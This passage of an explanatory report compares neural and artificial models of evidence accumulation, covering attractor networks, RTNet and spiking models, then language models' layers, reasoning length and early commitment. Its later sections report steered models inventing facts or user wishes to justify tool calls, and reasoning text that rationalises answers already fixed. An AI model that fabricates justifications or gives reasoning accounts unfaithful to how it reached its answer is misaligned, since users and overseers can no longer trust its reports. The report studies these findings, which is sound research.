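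Later work modeled that other system in more detail. Lo (2006) examined how the threshold depends on the strength of the connection from the cortex to the superior colliculus, the midbrain structure that seems to apply the threshold in monkeys. The threshold is then a property of that connection rather than a number in the researcher's code. Caution may have a different source. In *Neural dynamics implement a flexible decision bound with a fixed firing rate*, extra input to both populations controls the trade-off between speed and accuracy, while the firing rate that triggers a response stays the same, so a researcher could not detect a change in caution from the height of the threshold.

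Settling into an attractor is the best candidate for commitment to a choice. When the dots disappear, the winning population keeps firing, so the network stores its choice until it is time to respond. *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off* describes the approach to the attractor ("getting there") as the decision process.

However, strong enough later evidence can still reverse the network's choice, so the network does not commit in the strict sense. In simulations of the original 2,000-neuron model, opposing motion with a coherence above 70% always reversed the choice, however late it came. According to the reduced model, this happens because only one attractor exists when the input is that strong. Weaker opposing evidence may leave the choice in place, so whether the network has committed depends on how strong the later evidence is. In the rats that listened to clicks,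 by contrast, the influence of later evidence dropped to about zero.

Wong and Wang also had to add noise explicitly. Without it, at 0% coherence, the network would move to the saddle and stay there without ever choosing. Averaging over thousands of neurons had removed the irregular spiking that makes choices unpredictable in the full simulation, and the added noise replaces it. In *Brain mechanisms for perceptual and reward related decision making*, Deco, Rolls and colleagues (2013) found that such noise is still significant in networks of realistic size, with thousands of connections to each neuron.

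### A line that stores a running total

The two-population network shows that neurons could accumulate evidence this way, but not that a network would learn to. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained a network on a task they had also given to two monkeys. The monkeys saw moving, coloured dots, and a cue indicated whether to judge the direction or the colour. The researchers recorded from 388 single neurons and 1,014 small clusters of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, which helps control eye movements.

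The recordings showed that the irrelevant feature reached this area without being filtered out. In one monkey, strong irrelevant motion changed the activity more than moderate relevant motion did, yet it had almost no effect on the choice. Something within the area therefore had to determine which signal affected the choice.

The artificial network received a motion signal, a colour signal and the cue. Its output was a weighted sum of its units' activity, and training pushed that sum towards one of two values at the end of each trial, depending on the correct choice. Training did not specify how the network should compute this output. The researchers found an approximate line attractor in the trained network, which is a row of states where the network stays unless input moves it. Relevant evidence moves the state along the line, and its position stores the total evidence so far.

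A simplified example with two numbers shows how the same input can count in one context and not in the other. Let a be the position along the line and b the distance from it. At each step,

a(t+1) = a(t) + k·b(t)

b(t+1) = 0.5·b(t)

A pulse of motion sets b to 1. As the pulse dies away, it shifts a by k(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 2k. If k is 0.5 when the task is to judge motion, the pulse shifts a by 1, and a stays there. If k is 0 when the task is to judge colour, the pulse pushes the state just as far from the line, but the state returns to where it started.

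In the example, the final position is always a + 2k·b, a weighted sum of the state just after the pulse. Mante and colleagues call the corresponding weights in the full network the selection vector. The cue moves the network's activity to a region with a different selection vector. This also explains why activity in the monkeys' recordings swung away from the direction associated with the choice and then came back.

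A line attractor accumulates evidence but does not commit to a choice, because the state can rest anywhere on the line and new evidence can always move it. The network also needed no threshold, because the researchers set when the trial ended and then read the output, as in the version of the drift-diffusion model where the experimenter decides when the answer is due.

### One task, several solutions

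If every network that learned this task developed a line attractor, that would suggest the task requires one. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks on a similar task, ten with initial connection strengths from each of four ranges. All 40 learned the same solution, with one line attractor for each context.

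They then trained another network with a penalty that increased the more accurately a linear formula could reconstruct the first network's activity from the new network's. The new network also learned the task, but without line attractors. Its activity oscillated, and the two contexts differed in the shape of the path the activity followed rather than the region it occupied. So the task does not require a line attractor, and the 40 matching results reflect a bias in ordinary training towards simple solutions. Qian and Pehlevan also cite work by Pagan and colleagues, who found that a large population of trained networks covered only one small part of the range of solutions compatible with brain recordings.

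Qian and Pehlevan trained their networks to output the running total at every step, so it was expected that the networks would contain one. Only the way they stored it was left open. Finding a running total was more informative in the earlier network, trained by Mante and colleagues, because that network only had to give the right answer at the end.

On other tasks, networks develop different solutions without any penalty. *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2019) trained networks to report whether two inputs were both high. One network settled into a steady state when the inputs matched and oscillated when they differed, while others learned the same rule with different internal activity. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions among networks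 trained with identical settings. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports the same for networks that switch between rhythms. The solution depended on the initial connections, so the paper recommends checking any proposed mechanism across many training runs.

Even detailed recordings may be consistent with more than one mechanism. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted two kinds of model to monkeys' prefrontal activity. A model in which context changed how the area processed its inputs fitted as well as one in which context slightly changed the inputs themselves. Similar behaviour, or even similar activity, is therefore weak evidence that a trained network works like a monkey's brain or like another network.

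### Networks that match human response times

Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, aimed to match people's response times as well as their choices. Sixty people identified handwritten digits from 1 to 8 in images with varying amounts of noise, under instructions that stressed either speed or accuracy. Each person saw 480 images twice.

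RTNet has two parts. One is an image-recognition network whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Each time it processes an image, the program draws a new set of weights, so its outputs vary. The other part adds up the outputs. If pᵢ(t) is the output for digit i on pass t, the total after n passes is

Aᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1) + pᵢ(2) + … + pᵢ(n)

The program stops when any digit's total reaches a threshold, gives that digit as the answer, and counts the passes as its response time. Suppose the threshold is 3. An easy "7" that scores 0.9 on every pass takes four passes, and a hard one that scores 0.5 takes six. This is a race model, so the decision doesn't depend on how close the other totals are. The program answers "7" when the total for "7" reaches 3.0, even if the total for "1" is 2.9. Rafiei and colleagues recognise this as a limitation.

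The researchers trained 60 copies of RTNet from different starting points. Like people, RTNet was slower on hard images and when it was wrong, and its response times had a long right tail. It gave different answers to the same image 20% of the time, compared with 36% for people. It also predicted which images people would find hard or respond to slowly. How well the average of the other participants predicts a person's responses indicates how well any model could do. RTNet's correlation was 62.5% of that benchmark for accuracy, 79.6% for response time and 64.8% for confidence.

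RTNet's two parts account for different results. The image-recognition network learned which digits look alike, which helps it make predictions about individual images. The long tail and the trade-off between speed and accuracy depend on the accumulator and threshold, which the researchers took from existing race models. They adjusted the threshold separately for each instruction to match people's accuracy. They call RTNet's success "hardly surprising", given how much it resembles race models.

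RTNet's image-recognition network has no recurrent connections, so it retains nothing from one pass to the next. The same study also tested BLNet, a network with recurrent connections. BLNet was second to RTNet at predicting response times, with 64.4% of the possible correlation, but its predictions of accuracy were no better than chance, and the distribution of its response times was often skewed in the wrong direction.

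BLNet has no stopping mechanism of its own either. The researchers read its output at each of eight steps and recorded a response as soon as the output passed a threshold. *Empirically Identifying and Computationally Modeling the Brain–Behavior Relationship for Human Scene Categorization* describes a similar procedure for another recurrent network, in which the researchers choose a confidence level and record a decision once the network reaches it. They decide how much evidence is enough, and the network could keep running in the same way past that level.

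Duggins and Eliasmith (2024), in *A Spiking Neural Model of Decision Making and the Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off*, instead built the accumulator and threshold out of simulated spiking neurons. In their model, connection strengths replace the drift-diffusion model's parameters and produce individual differences in speed and accuracy. Irregular spiking produces the variation between trials, for which the standard drift-diffusion model needs extra parameters.

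Duggins and Eliasmith compared their network with data from four experiments, including one in which 55 people watched two stocks rise and fall and chose when to stop and pick one. They fitted the network only to response times, or to the number of price changes people watched, and it also predicted accuracy. The ordinary drift-diffusion model fitted the response times but often predicted accuracy wrongly. When they weakened certain connections, the network became slower and less accurate, as older people do, but weakening some other connections did not have this effect. These results are good reasons to think neurons could carry out something like drift-diffusion. They don't show that a network would learn to do so, because the researchers designed this one to do it.

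*Spiking Neural Models for Decision-Making Tasks with Learning* (Jaffard, Mezzadri and colleagues, 2025) adds learning to a spiking model of decision-making. The network sorts objects into categories, each with its own output neurons. Each spike from these neurons counts as one unit of evidence for their category, and the network chooses the first category to reach a set count, unless a deadline passes first.

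Jaffard and colleagues proved that such counts behave much like a diffusion process. Suppose a neuron fires at random, 50 times per second on average. After 2 seconds, its count has a mean of 100 and a variance of 100. A diffusion process with a drift rate of 50 and noise of √50 has the same mean and variance at every moment. They call this a drift-diffusion model, but each category has its own total, so in this report's terms it is a race. Their full network, in which neurons influence one another, corresponds to a version with correlated noise.

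The network learns by adjusting each connection using only local information, as real neurons are thought to do. To test it, the researchers asked people online to classify rockets that varied in four features, only one of which mattered. With practice, the network learns which feature points to which category, but not how much evidence to wait for. This learning sets the drift rates that other models take as given.

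### Learned and supplied parts

| Network | What training produced | What the researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Two-population network | nothing | connections, noise, threshold |
| Motion-or-colour network | line attractor, selection vector | two target outputs, time of the answer |
| RTNet | digit recognition, variability of the weights | eight options, accumulator, threshold |
| Spiking drift-diffusion network | nothing learned from practising the task | accumulator and threshold, with settings fitted to people |
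| Spiking category network | links from features to categories | categories, counters, threshold, deadline |

A network may be able to decide even if researchers supplied some of its parts. The monkeys did not choose their two targets, and the fruit flies presumably did not learn the voltage at which their neurons fire. If only learned parts counted, the flies would not decide even in the technical sense.

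Whether something decides in the technical sense depends more on where its parts are than on where they came from. Evidence must accumulate inside the system said to decide, and the total must trigger the choice there. The complete RTNet program meets this condition because it includes the accumulator and threshold. The image-recognition network inside it does not, because it only processes an image without retaining it. "RTNet decides" can therefore be true in the technical sense when "the neural network in RTNet decides" is false. The network trained by Mante and colleagues learned to accumulate evidence, but its total triggers nothing. The two-population network contains both accumulation and competition, but another system still has to detect the winner and respond.

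Where the parts came from matters when someone says that a network decided for itself. The researchers who set RTNet's threshold determined its policy, in Shadlen and Roskies's sense, so a hasty answer from RTNet is not evidence of what it values.

Researchers could let a recurrent network learn its own policy for when to answer. They would give it three outputs, "left", "right" and "wait", reward correct answers, and apply a small penalty for each step of waiting. If they then increased the penalty during training, a network with a learned threshold should start answering at a lower total. They could also hold its internal total just below the level at which it usually answers and check that it keeps waiting. To test for commitment, they could make it wait for a signal before answering, as the rats did, and find out when contrary evidence stops changing its choice.

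## Whether language models accumulate evidence

A recurrent network receives each piece of evidence once, so it must carry something forward if that evidence is to affect a later choice. A transformer doesn't have to, because the vectors it computes for earlier tokens stay in memory, and attention can draw on all of them each time the model produces a new token. In this respect a language model is more like a person with a written list than a monkey watching dots that vanish soon after they appear.

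Suppose a model has read 22 As and 18 Bs in mixed order and has to report which letter was more common. A single attention step could code each A as +1 and each B as −1, and give all 40 letters the same weight, 1/40. The result is (22 − 18)/40 = 0.1, which is positive and so correctly indicates A. Every letter counts equally, as it would for a perfect accumulator, but the step keeps no running total.

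Unlike a brain, a standard forward pass also can't run longer when a choice is hard. A model with 32 layers runs all 32, whether the answer is clear by the tenth layer or still unclear at the last. A single forward pass therefore has no counterpart to response time unless researchers define one.

Language models might still accumulate evidence in three places:

| Where | Possible decision variable | What ends the process |
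|---|---|---|
| Layers of one forward pass | lead of one answer's score over another's | the last layer |
| Tokens of the input | count or lead carried from one item to the next | the end of the input, or an early answer |
| Reasoning text | written tally, or probability of each answer if the model had to answer now | a marker that ends the reasoning, or a limit on its length |

A language model's output can end the accumulation of evidence only when the model is writing reasoning text or is free to answer before all the input has arrived.

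### Layers as time

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the vector it receives. Apart from a rescaling step, the final lead of one answer over another is therefore the sum of contributions from the starting vector and each layer. Suppose the correct answer's lead starts at zero and five layers contribute −1, −2, +1, +3 and +2. The running totals are −1, −3, −2, +1 and +3, so the wrong answer leads until the fourth layer puts the correct one ahead.

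Researchers can follow such a lead with the logit lens, which applies a model's final scoring step to the activations at an earlier layer. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, used this method to study 18 language models with between 124 million and 405 billion parameters, and two image models. Many of their questions had a tempting wrong answer. For example, Chicago is much better known than Springfield, the capital of Illinois, and a whale, which is a mammal, is easy to mistake for a fish.

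They defined two measures. "Time to decision" is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead until the end (layer 4 in the example). "Change of mind" is the wrong answer's largest lead at any layer, minus any lead it still has at the last layer (3 in the example). Both were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, although "change of mind" did not follow this pattern for syllogisms or for questions involving gender stereotypes. On state and national capitals, a model with 13 billion parameters favoured the tempting city in its middle layers and the capital later. The smallest model favoured the tempting city throughout, while the largest always favoured the capital.

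Hu and colleagues then compared the models with people, using accuracy, response times, typing patterns and mouse movements. Measures that combined all the layers improved predictions of human behaviour beyond those from the final layer alone. Many individual combinations of measure, model and task predicted almost nothing, and larger models were not always better predictors. The results suggest that some questions are hard for people and language models for similar reasons.

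They are weaker evidence of accumulation. The whole question is available from the start, so the layers don't receive successive samples of evidence. Nothing happens when the lead changes sign. Someone who saw only the +1 after layer 4 in the example could not tell whether the correct answer would stay ahead, since layer 5 might have contributed −2. "Time to decision" depends on the later layers and on the researchers' knowledge of the correct answer, so the network can't be using it to stop.

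*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026), a preprint that compares brain recordings with language models, applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. For 16 of 20 true statements, the correct final word became the top prediction between layers 20 and 28, but the remaining layers still ran. Engineers can avoid this extra computation with "early exit" techniques, which take the answer from an earlier layer once the prediction looks settled. If the engineers choose how settled it must be, the program has something like a threshold but, as with RTNet, the trained network inside it does not.

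### Counting letters one at a time

The input is a more natural place to look for accumulation because evidence can arrive there piece by piece. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed language models one letter per turn of a conversation and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The standard version had 40 letters, split 22 to 18. Others had 20 or 60 letters, a smaller or larger imbalance, or irrelevant letters mixed in.

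The task requires only a running difference between the two counts, as with the coin tosses in Wald's test. The format suits this method because the tokens at each turn could hold the difference so far, updated with the new letter.

The researchers tested seven fairly small models, each with at most 12 billion parameters active per token, and no frontier models. They inserted the response "WAIT" for the model at every letter but the last, so that each model saw the whole series. At the last letter, the model either answered directly or wrote reasoning text first, with the same history in both cases.

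Each answer's score was −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct letter. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives each letter 0.5 scores 0.69. Direct answers averaged close to 0.69, and were worse than that in all but the two conditions with the greatest imbalance. Scores also got worse as the series grew longer, even though the difference between the counts grew from 2 in 20 letters to 6 in 60.

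A model can score near 0.69 even if it is right more than half the time, because the score penalizes overconfidence. For example, a model that is right on 60% of trials but always gives its preferred letter a probability of 0.9 scores 0.98, which is worse than 0.69.

Xue and colleagues also estimated the integration weights, by fitting the model's final preference y with a weighted sum of the letters:

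y = b + w(1)x(1) + w(2)x(2) + … + w(T)x(T)

Here x(i) is +1 if letter i is one target, −1 if it is the other and 0 if it is neither, and w(i) is the weight of position i. A perfect counter would have equal weights. In direct answers, the first letter or so had some influence, most of the series had little, and the last few letters had a lot. After reasoning, the weights were nearly equal, and the scores improved at every length and every degree of imbalance.

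The strong influence of late letters is what a leaky accumulator would produce, because it gradually loses early evidence. However, the researchers warn that integration weights describe how the input relates to the answer and do not measure an accumulator inside the model. For example, two different models could produce the same integration weights, with each letter counting 0.9 times as much as the one after it. One keeps a running total that loses a tenth of its value at every turn. The other keeps no total and looks back over all the letters when it answers, attending to each one 0.9 times as much as the next.

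Equal weights after reasoning don't show that the model has an accumulator either, but the reasoning text is more informative. In most of the trials the researchers inspected, the model went back through the letters and wrote down counts before answering, and sometimes it went through them again to check. When it answered, it attended partly to the written counts. Its attention to the original letters was still concentrated on the first and last ones, as in direct answers, so more even attention to the letters at that step can't explain the more even weights.

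Xue and colleagues conclude that reasoning probably constructs a count that is missing when a model answers directly. They acknowledge that the count may instead have formed as the model read the letters, and that reasoning only made it easier to use. They did not check the activations for such a count, and they chose the detailed examples of reasoning for illustration. They suggest altering the written counts to see whether the answer changes.

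Another test would be to change the stored vectors for a few early letters just before the last letter arrives. If the model has been carrying a total forward, the change should hardly affect its answer, because the total already includes those letters. If the model instead goes back to the stored vectors for each letter, its answer should reflect the change.

The reasoning text got much longer as the number of letters increased, but only slightly longer when the two counts were closer together. In the drift-diffusion model, close decisions take much longer. The small difference here is only weak evidence against a threshold, because the task leaves little room to stop early, even on the easier series. A perfect counter that stopped once one letter had an outright majority, 21 out of 40, would on average reach about the 37th letter with a 22–18 split and the 34th with a 24–16 split.

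In a second experiment, the models played ten games of 20 letters in one conversation. They answered directly and learned after each game whether they had been right. Over the ten games, their choices became more confident, but their scores got worse and the last letter gained influence, so feedback didn't teach them to count. The scores could have worsened because the models grew more overconfident, even if they made no more errors. The conversation was also getting longer, so the feedback may not have caused the change.

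These games allowed the models to answer early, which they did about 12% of the time. A model with a threshold should answer early mainly when one letter has a large lead. Xue and colleagues excluded the early answers from their analysis of integration weights and did not test whether early answers followed a large lead.

In at least one setting, transformer language models can learn to carry a running count across tokens, even though they could attend to the earlier text again. Xue and colleagues cite earlier work that found a production model tracking the number of characters in a line to predict line breaks. The characters are not evidence for one answer over another, though, so the model is not accumulating evidence when it counts them.

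### Activity driven by input or by the network itself

In the rats that judged streams of clicks, the clicks drove the brain activity at first, and internal dynamics took over around the moment of commitment. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* looked for a similar contrast between brains and language models. Its method describes activity as

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + noise

where x is the state of the neurons or network and u is the input. The input-driven share is the fraction of the variation in the next state that the input alone predicts. The self-driven share is the extra fraction that becomes predictable once the current state is known as well.

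In recordings from rats' orbitofrontal cortex, the input-driven share was 0.10 and the self-driven share was 0.73. In five language models processing short statements, where t counts tokens, the input-driven share was between 0.48 and 0.56 and the self-driven share between 0.26 and 0.33.

This contrast depends heavily on how the researcher describes the input. The analysis summarised the rats' input with two numbers at each moment and the models' input with eight. When the researcher re-examined two of the models with only two numbers, their input-driven share fell to about 0.2, so they too counted as mainly self-driven. With eight numbers for both rats and models, the original contrast held, but eight numbers about a rat's task need not contain as much information as eight about a text. For the rats, u also omits signals that the orbitofrontal cortex receives from other brain areas. If those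 signals change slowly, the current state will help to predict the next one, and the method will count the signals' influence as self-driven.

The preprint therefore treats the comparison as descriptive and relies more on a controlled experiment. The researcher trained three recurrent designs and three non-recurrent ones, including a transformer, on the click task until they were about equally accurate. A network counted as committed once its probability for one choice passed 0.9 and never again fell below 0.5. At that point, the persistence of activity, meaning how slowly disturbances faded, increased more in the recurrent networks than in the others. The difference was clearest when the networks had to wait after the clicks ended. When the clicks continued until the end of the trial, one non-recurrent design showed a larger increase than two of the recurrent designs.

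The preprint also tested whether persistence increased when language models produced an answer in generated text. It found no increase, but the measurements were too imprecise to rule out one as large as that in rats. The models also gave short answers, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason at length.

### Reasoning length and response time

A model that writes reasoning text can spend more computation on harder problems, so the number of tokens is an obvious counterpart of response time. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) found that token counts are related to people's response times. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the main figures. Across seven reasoning tasks, the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text had an average correlation of 0.57 with people's response times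 on individual problems within a task. When both measures were averaged over each task, the correlation across tasks was 0.97.

The first figure means that reasoning length accounts for about a third of the variation in response times within a typical task, which is substantial for a model that nobody trained to match human timing. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because it is based on seven points and the tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

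Hu and Wang summarise three objections published by critics. Vankov and colleagues found that changing the reasoning-effort setting of another model, GPT-OSS-120B, had a negligible effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found long reasoning for trivial problems such as 2 + 2, and suggested that the length reflects learned wordiness. Yueqing Hu, who later wrote the follow-up with Wang, argued that the reasoning text may help the model to continue without faithfully showing the computation behind its answer. Dujmović argued that similar timing in people and models does not imply a similar mechanism, since a bird and a car both take longer to travel further but move in different ways.

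De Varda and colleagues replied that the similarity is a reliable finding about what makes problems demanding, and that they were not claiming people and models use the same algorithm. They added that people's reports of their own reasoning are not transparent either. According to the McGovern Institute, where the researchers work, they think the model's computations probably take place in an abstract form rather than in language, because the reasoning it writes out often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right.

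This reply answers Dujmović, but it also limits what the finding can show about accumulation. A person counting the letters on a page takes longer when the page is longer, and so does a model that counts them in writing. Their times would be closely correlated even if neither accumulated evidence to a threshold. Support for the drift-diffusion model came from its predictions of the spread of response times and of how errors differ from correct responses, not just of which problems take longest.

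Researchers could test similar predictions by running a model many times on the same problem. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from problems in a 2025 mathematics competition. For 72% of the problems that produced both right and wrong answers, the longer answer was more likely to be wrong. People's wrong answers are also often slower than their right ones, and some accumulation models predict this. But a language model would also write longer wrong answers if it made a mistake and kept trying to recover.

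#### Changing the effort setting

Raising the threshold in an accumulation process should make choices slower and more accurate, but a language model's reasoning-effort setting may not act as such a threshold. Hu and Wang gave six tasks to two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort. The correlation with human response times was almost the same at every level. They conclude that the models learn during training how much reasoning each problem needs, and that the setting caps its length.

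The evidence for this conclusion is weak because the setting had little effect on length in most tasks, and almost none in arithmetic. Hu and Wang say that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the setting did not change the length. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive, although the average correlations were very close.

The comparisons within arithmetic better answer the objection that the longer reasoning is only wordiness. The models wrote more for the harder kind of problem in 47 of 48 comparisons. Some of these differences are easy to explain, because adding three numbers gives a model more to write down than adding two. Carrying is a better test, because 27 + 15 requires it and 22 + 15 does not, but the two problems are equally long. Carrying reliably slowed people and lengthened the larger model's reasoning when the problems used digits, but it did not reliably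 slow people when the problems used words.

The correlation with human response times also depends on training. Hu and Wang cite earlier work in which models learned to imitate the reasoning texts of models trained with rewards. The imitators still wrote long reasoning texts, but the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.34. So a model that writes long reasoning texts doesn't necessarily spend the most effort on the problems people find hardest.

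#### Choosing between explanations

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) used problems whose form reveals less about their difficulty. Each problem gives the beginning and end of a short story, and the task is to choose which of two events better explains what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in front of everyone. The 120 human participants each answered 40 of the 160 problems.

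Longer problems take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of problem length from both measures. Among seven reasoning models, the remaining correlation between reasoning length and people's response time ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. The models also tended to fail on the same problems as people. People were right 82.5% of the time on problems DeepSeek-R1 solved and 47.8% on those it got wrong.

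Arthur used DeepSeek-V3 as a non-reasoning baseline and told it to think step by step. The correlation between how much it wrote and how long people took was 0.20, the lowest of any model but not reliably lower than DeepSeek-R1's 0.33. The experiment therefore supports a link between the two measures, but it is less clear that the link is stronger in reasoning models.

Arthur also ran three models repeatedly with random sampling and averaged the length of their reasoning. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Averaging reduces the influence of unusually long or short runs, much as researchers average over many people. But an accumulation model is supposed to explain the variation between runs, so a test for accumulation would have to measure that variation, which averaging removes.

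### What ends the reasoning

Reasoning text ends when the sampler picks a special marker, unless the program reaches a length limit first. This would resemble stopping at a threshold if the marker became likely once the evidence for an answer reached a certain level.

Reasoning models often keep writing long after they reach the correct answer. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a model reached the correct answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the three models they tested wrote further steps after the correct answer in more than half of their correct solutions.

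The steps a language model takes after first reaching the correct answer, which they regard as redundant, could also be part of accumulating evidence. In the drift-diffusion model, the running total usually favours the correct option for some time before it reaches the threshold, and stopping as soon as it favoured either option would cause many mistakes. Researchers know which answer is correct when it first appears, but the language model may still need to check it. A trained habit of checking everything twice would also produce extra steps, so their presence doesn't show that there is a threshold.

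Huang and colleagues then used a search procedure to find shorter solutions. It extends several partial texts at once and retains those with the highest average log-probability per token:

Φ = (1/k) · [log p(1) + log p(2) + … + log p(k)]

Here p(i) is the probability that the model gave to token i, and k is the number of tokens so far. The search ends when the end marker appears among the leading candidates for the next token. On 100 mathematics problems, this raised one model's accuracy from 84% with ordinary sampling to 92%, and cut the average reasoning from 3,126 tokens to 2,213. Ranking texts by the probability of their latest token alone made the reasoning even shorter but lowered accuracy to 79%, so stopping at the first opportunity does not improve accuracy unless the preceding text is good.

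In the more successful search, the end marker usually ranked first among the candidates when it appeared. Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models "implicitly know" when to stop. The experiment shows that these models give high average probability to some short, correct solutions. But the search compares several texts, while an ordinary run produces only one. Huang and colleagues also note that the marker's probability can be fairly low at the end of a good short solution, in which case ordinary sampling would probably continue. So the signal the search uses to stop may not stop the model in normal use.

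Researchers could look for a threshold in ordinary reasoning by interrupting it at many points, making the model answer immediately, and recording the probability of its most likely answer. If reasoning on both easy and hard problems tended to end when this probability reached about the same level, that would resemble the activity in LIP, which reaches a common level before an eye movement. Some choices are predictable before the reasoning begins, so they would also have to check that the probability builds up as the model writes.

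Researchers would then need to find activity that represents the model's confidence in its answer and raise it slightly in the middle of a solution, without changing the text so far. If the model stops reasoning when its confidence reaches a threshold, it should produce the end marker sooner and make more mistakes. If only its stated confidence changes and the reasoning goes on as before, something else is ending the reasoning.

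## Whether language models commit to a choice before stating it

A model that writes out its reasoning may settle on a choice well before it finishes writing, or even before it starts. Esakkiraja and colleagues argue that models often encode a course of action first and reason about it afterwards, and several other groups have published similar findings. Most of these experiments measured how early an observer can predict the choice, while fewer measured how long the choice could still have changed.

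### Predicting a tool call before the first word

Esakkiraja and colleagues used two sets of requests. In When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or admit that the tools can't help. In BFCL, some requests plainly fit an available tool and the rest fit none. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher reading for a random request where the model called a tool than for a random one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

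Just before the first word of reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.9 for both main models on both sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. About 5% of the way through the reasoning, the score dropped, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The early predictions matched those at the end more than 80% of the time.

The researchers suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty that the reasoning introduces, but it may instead result from where the probes read the activity. The early probe always reads it at the same point in the prompt, whereas a point 5% into the text falls on a different word for each request, and the activity there is also used to predict the next word.

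AUROC is the same measure as the choice probability that neuroscientists calculated for monkeys' neurons, but the two results aren't comparable. The neuroscientists compared trials with identical dots, whereas the probes classified different requests and could score well by detecting anything in a request that makes a tool call appropriate.

### Pushing the early signal

To test whether the signal affects behaviour, the researchers steered the models towards or away from tool calls, using 100 new requests for each direction. With the strongest push and with reasoning text switched on, these proportions of choices flipped:

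| Model and requests | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7 to 79%, although the weakest push flipped only 3% of choices in one condition. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none, so the effect depends on the direction of the push, not just its size.

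When steering induced a tool call, the reasoning text usually justified it. Two AI judges compared the steered and unsteered responses and agreed on how to classify 58 of the When2Call cases in which Qwen3-4B switched to calling a tool. In 53 of these, they found that the model had invented facts, default values or user wishes to justify the call. When steering prevented a call, the text was more often indecisive. Without steering, Qwen3-4B called the search tool after five sentences when asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton. With steering, it wrote 2.87 times as much, expressed doubt about whether it needed to name the state, and ended by asking for more details.

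These experiments show that the direction influences tool calls, but not that the early state alone determines them. The researchers calculated the vector from activity before the reasoning, but they applied it both while the model read the request and while it wrote its response, so it could have worked partly by changing the reasoning. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it wrote reasoning text. On When2Call, the strongest steering towards a tool call flipped 62% of choices with reasoning text and 29% without it. That difference would be hard to explain if the early state had already fixed the choice.

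### Planning a rhyme

Intervening at only one early point would be a better test, and experiments on rhyme come closer to it. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku selects a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends with it. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) describe that study as qualitative and propose a simpler method that works on many models, including some with as few as 1 billion parameters. They added a vector to the activity at the end of one line, which changed the rhyme at the end of the next. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, as one would expect if the model were preparing for it.

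*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found less planning in small models. It identified features connected with a rhyme sound, multiplied their activity by seven, and changed the rhyme in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The difference may come from the steering methods. The paper also gave a model the words it had written under steering and let it supply the rhyme without steering. The original rhyme came back about 60% of the time, even though the model had written the preceding words while being steered toward a different one.

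The early activity affects what the model writes next, but even after writing words suited to one rhyme, the model can end the line on another. This looks like a plan that can still change. Rhyme is also an unusual case, because the first line largely determines the sound that the second must end with. Some of the activity that researchers interpret as a plan may instead represent that requirement.

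### Answers that come before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for signs that models had settled on an answer before stating it. They used four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether a statement followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a claim about sport was plausible. The five models had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters and were ordinary chat models told to think step by step, not models trained to reason at length.

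A probe read the activity at the last token before the reasoning text. The researchers also took runs that had ended in a correct answer and replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or an edited version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Question | Probe's AUROC | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
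|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes did worst on logic questions, where reasoning text generally helped the models most. For example, reasoning text raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. The models seem to work out many answers to these questions as they write.

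Cox and colleagues treat the small effect of removing the reasoning as direct evidence that the answer existed before the reasoning. But a model without the reasoning text can still work out an answer from the question when it has to respond. That would explain why removing the reasoning changed few answers to logic questions, even though the early probes predicted those answers poorly.

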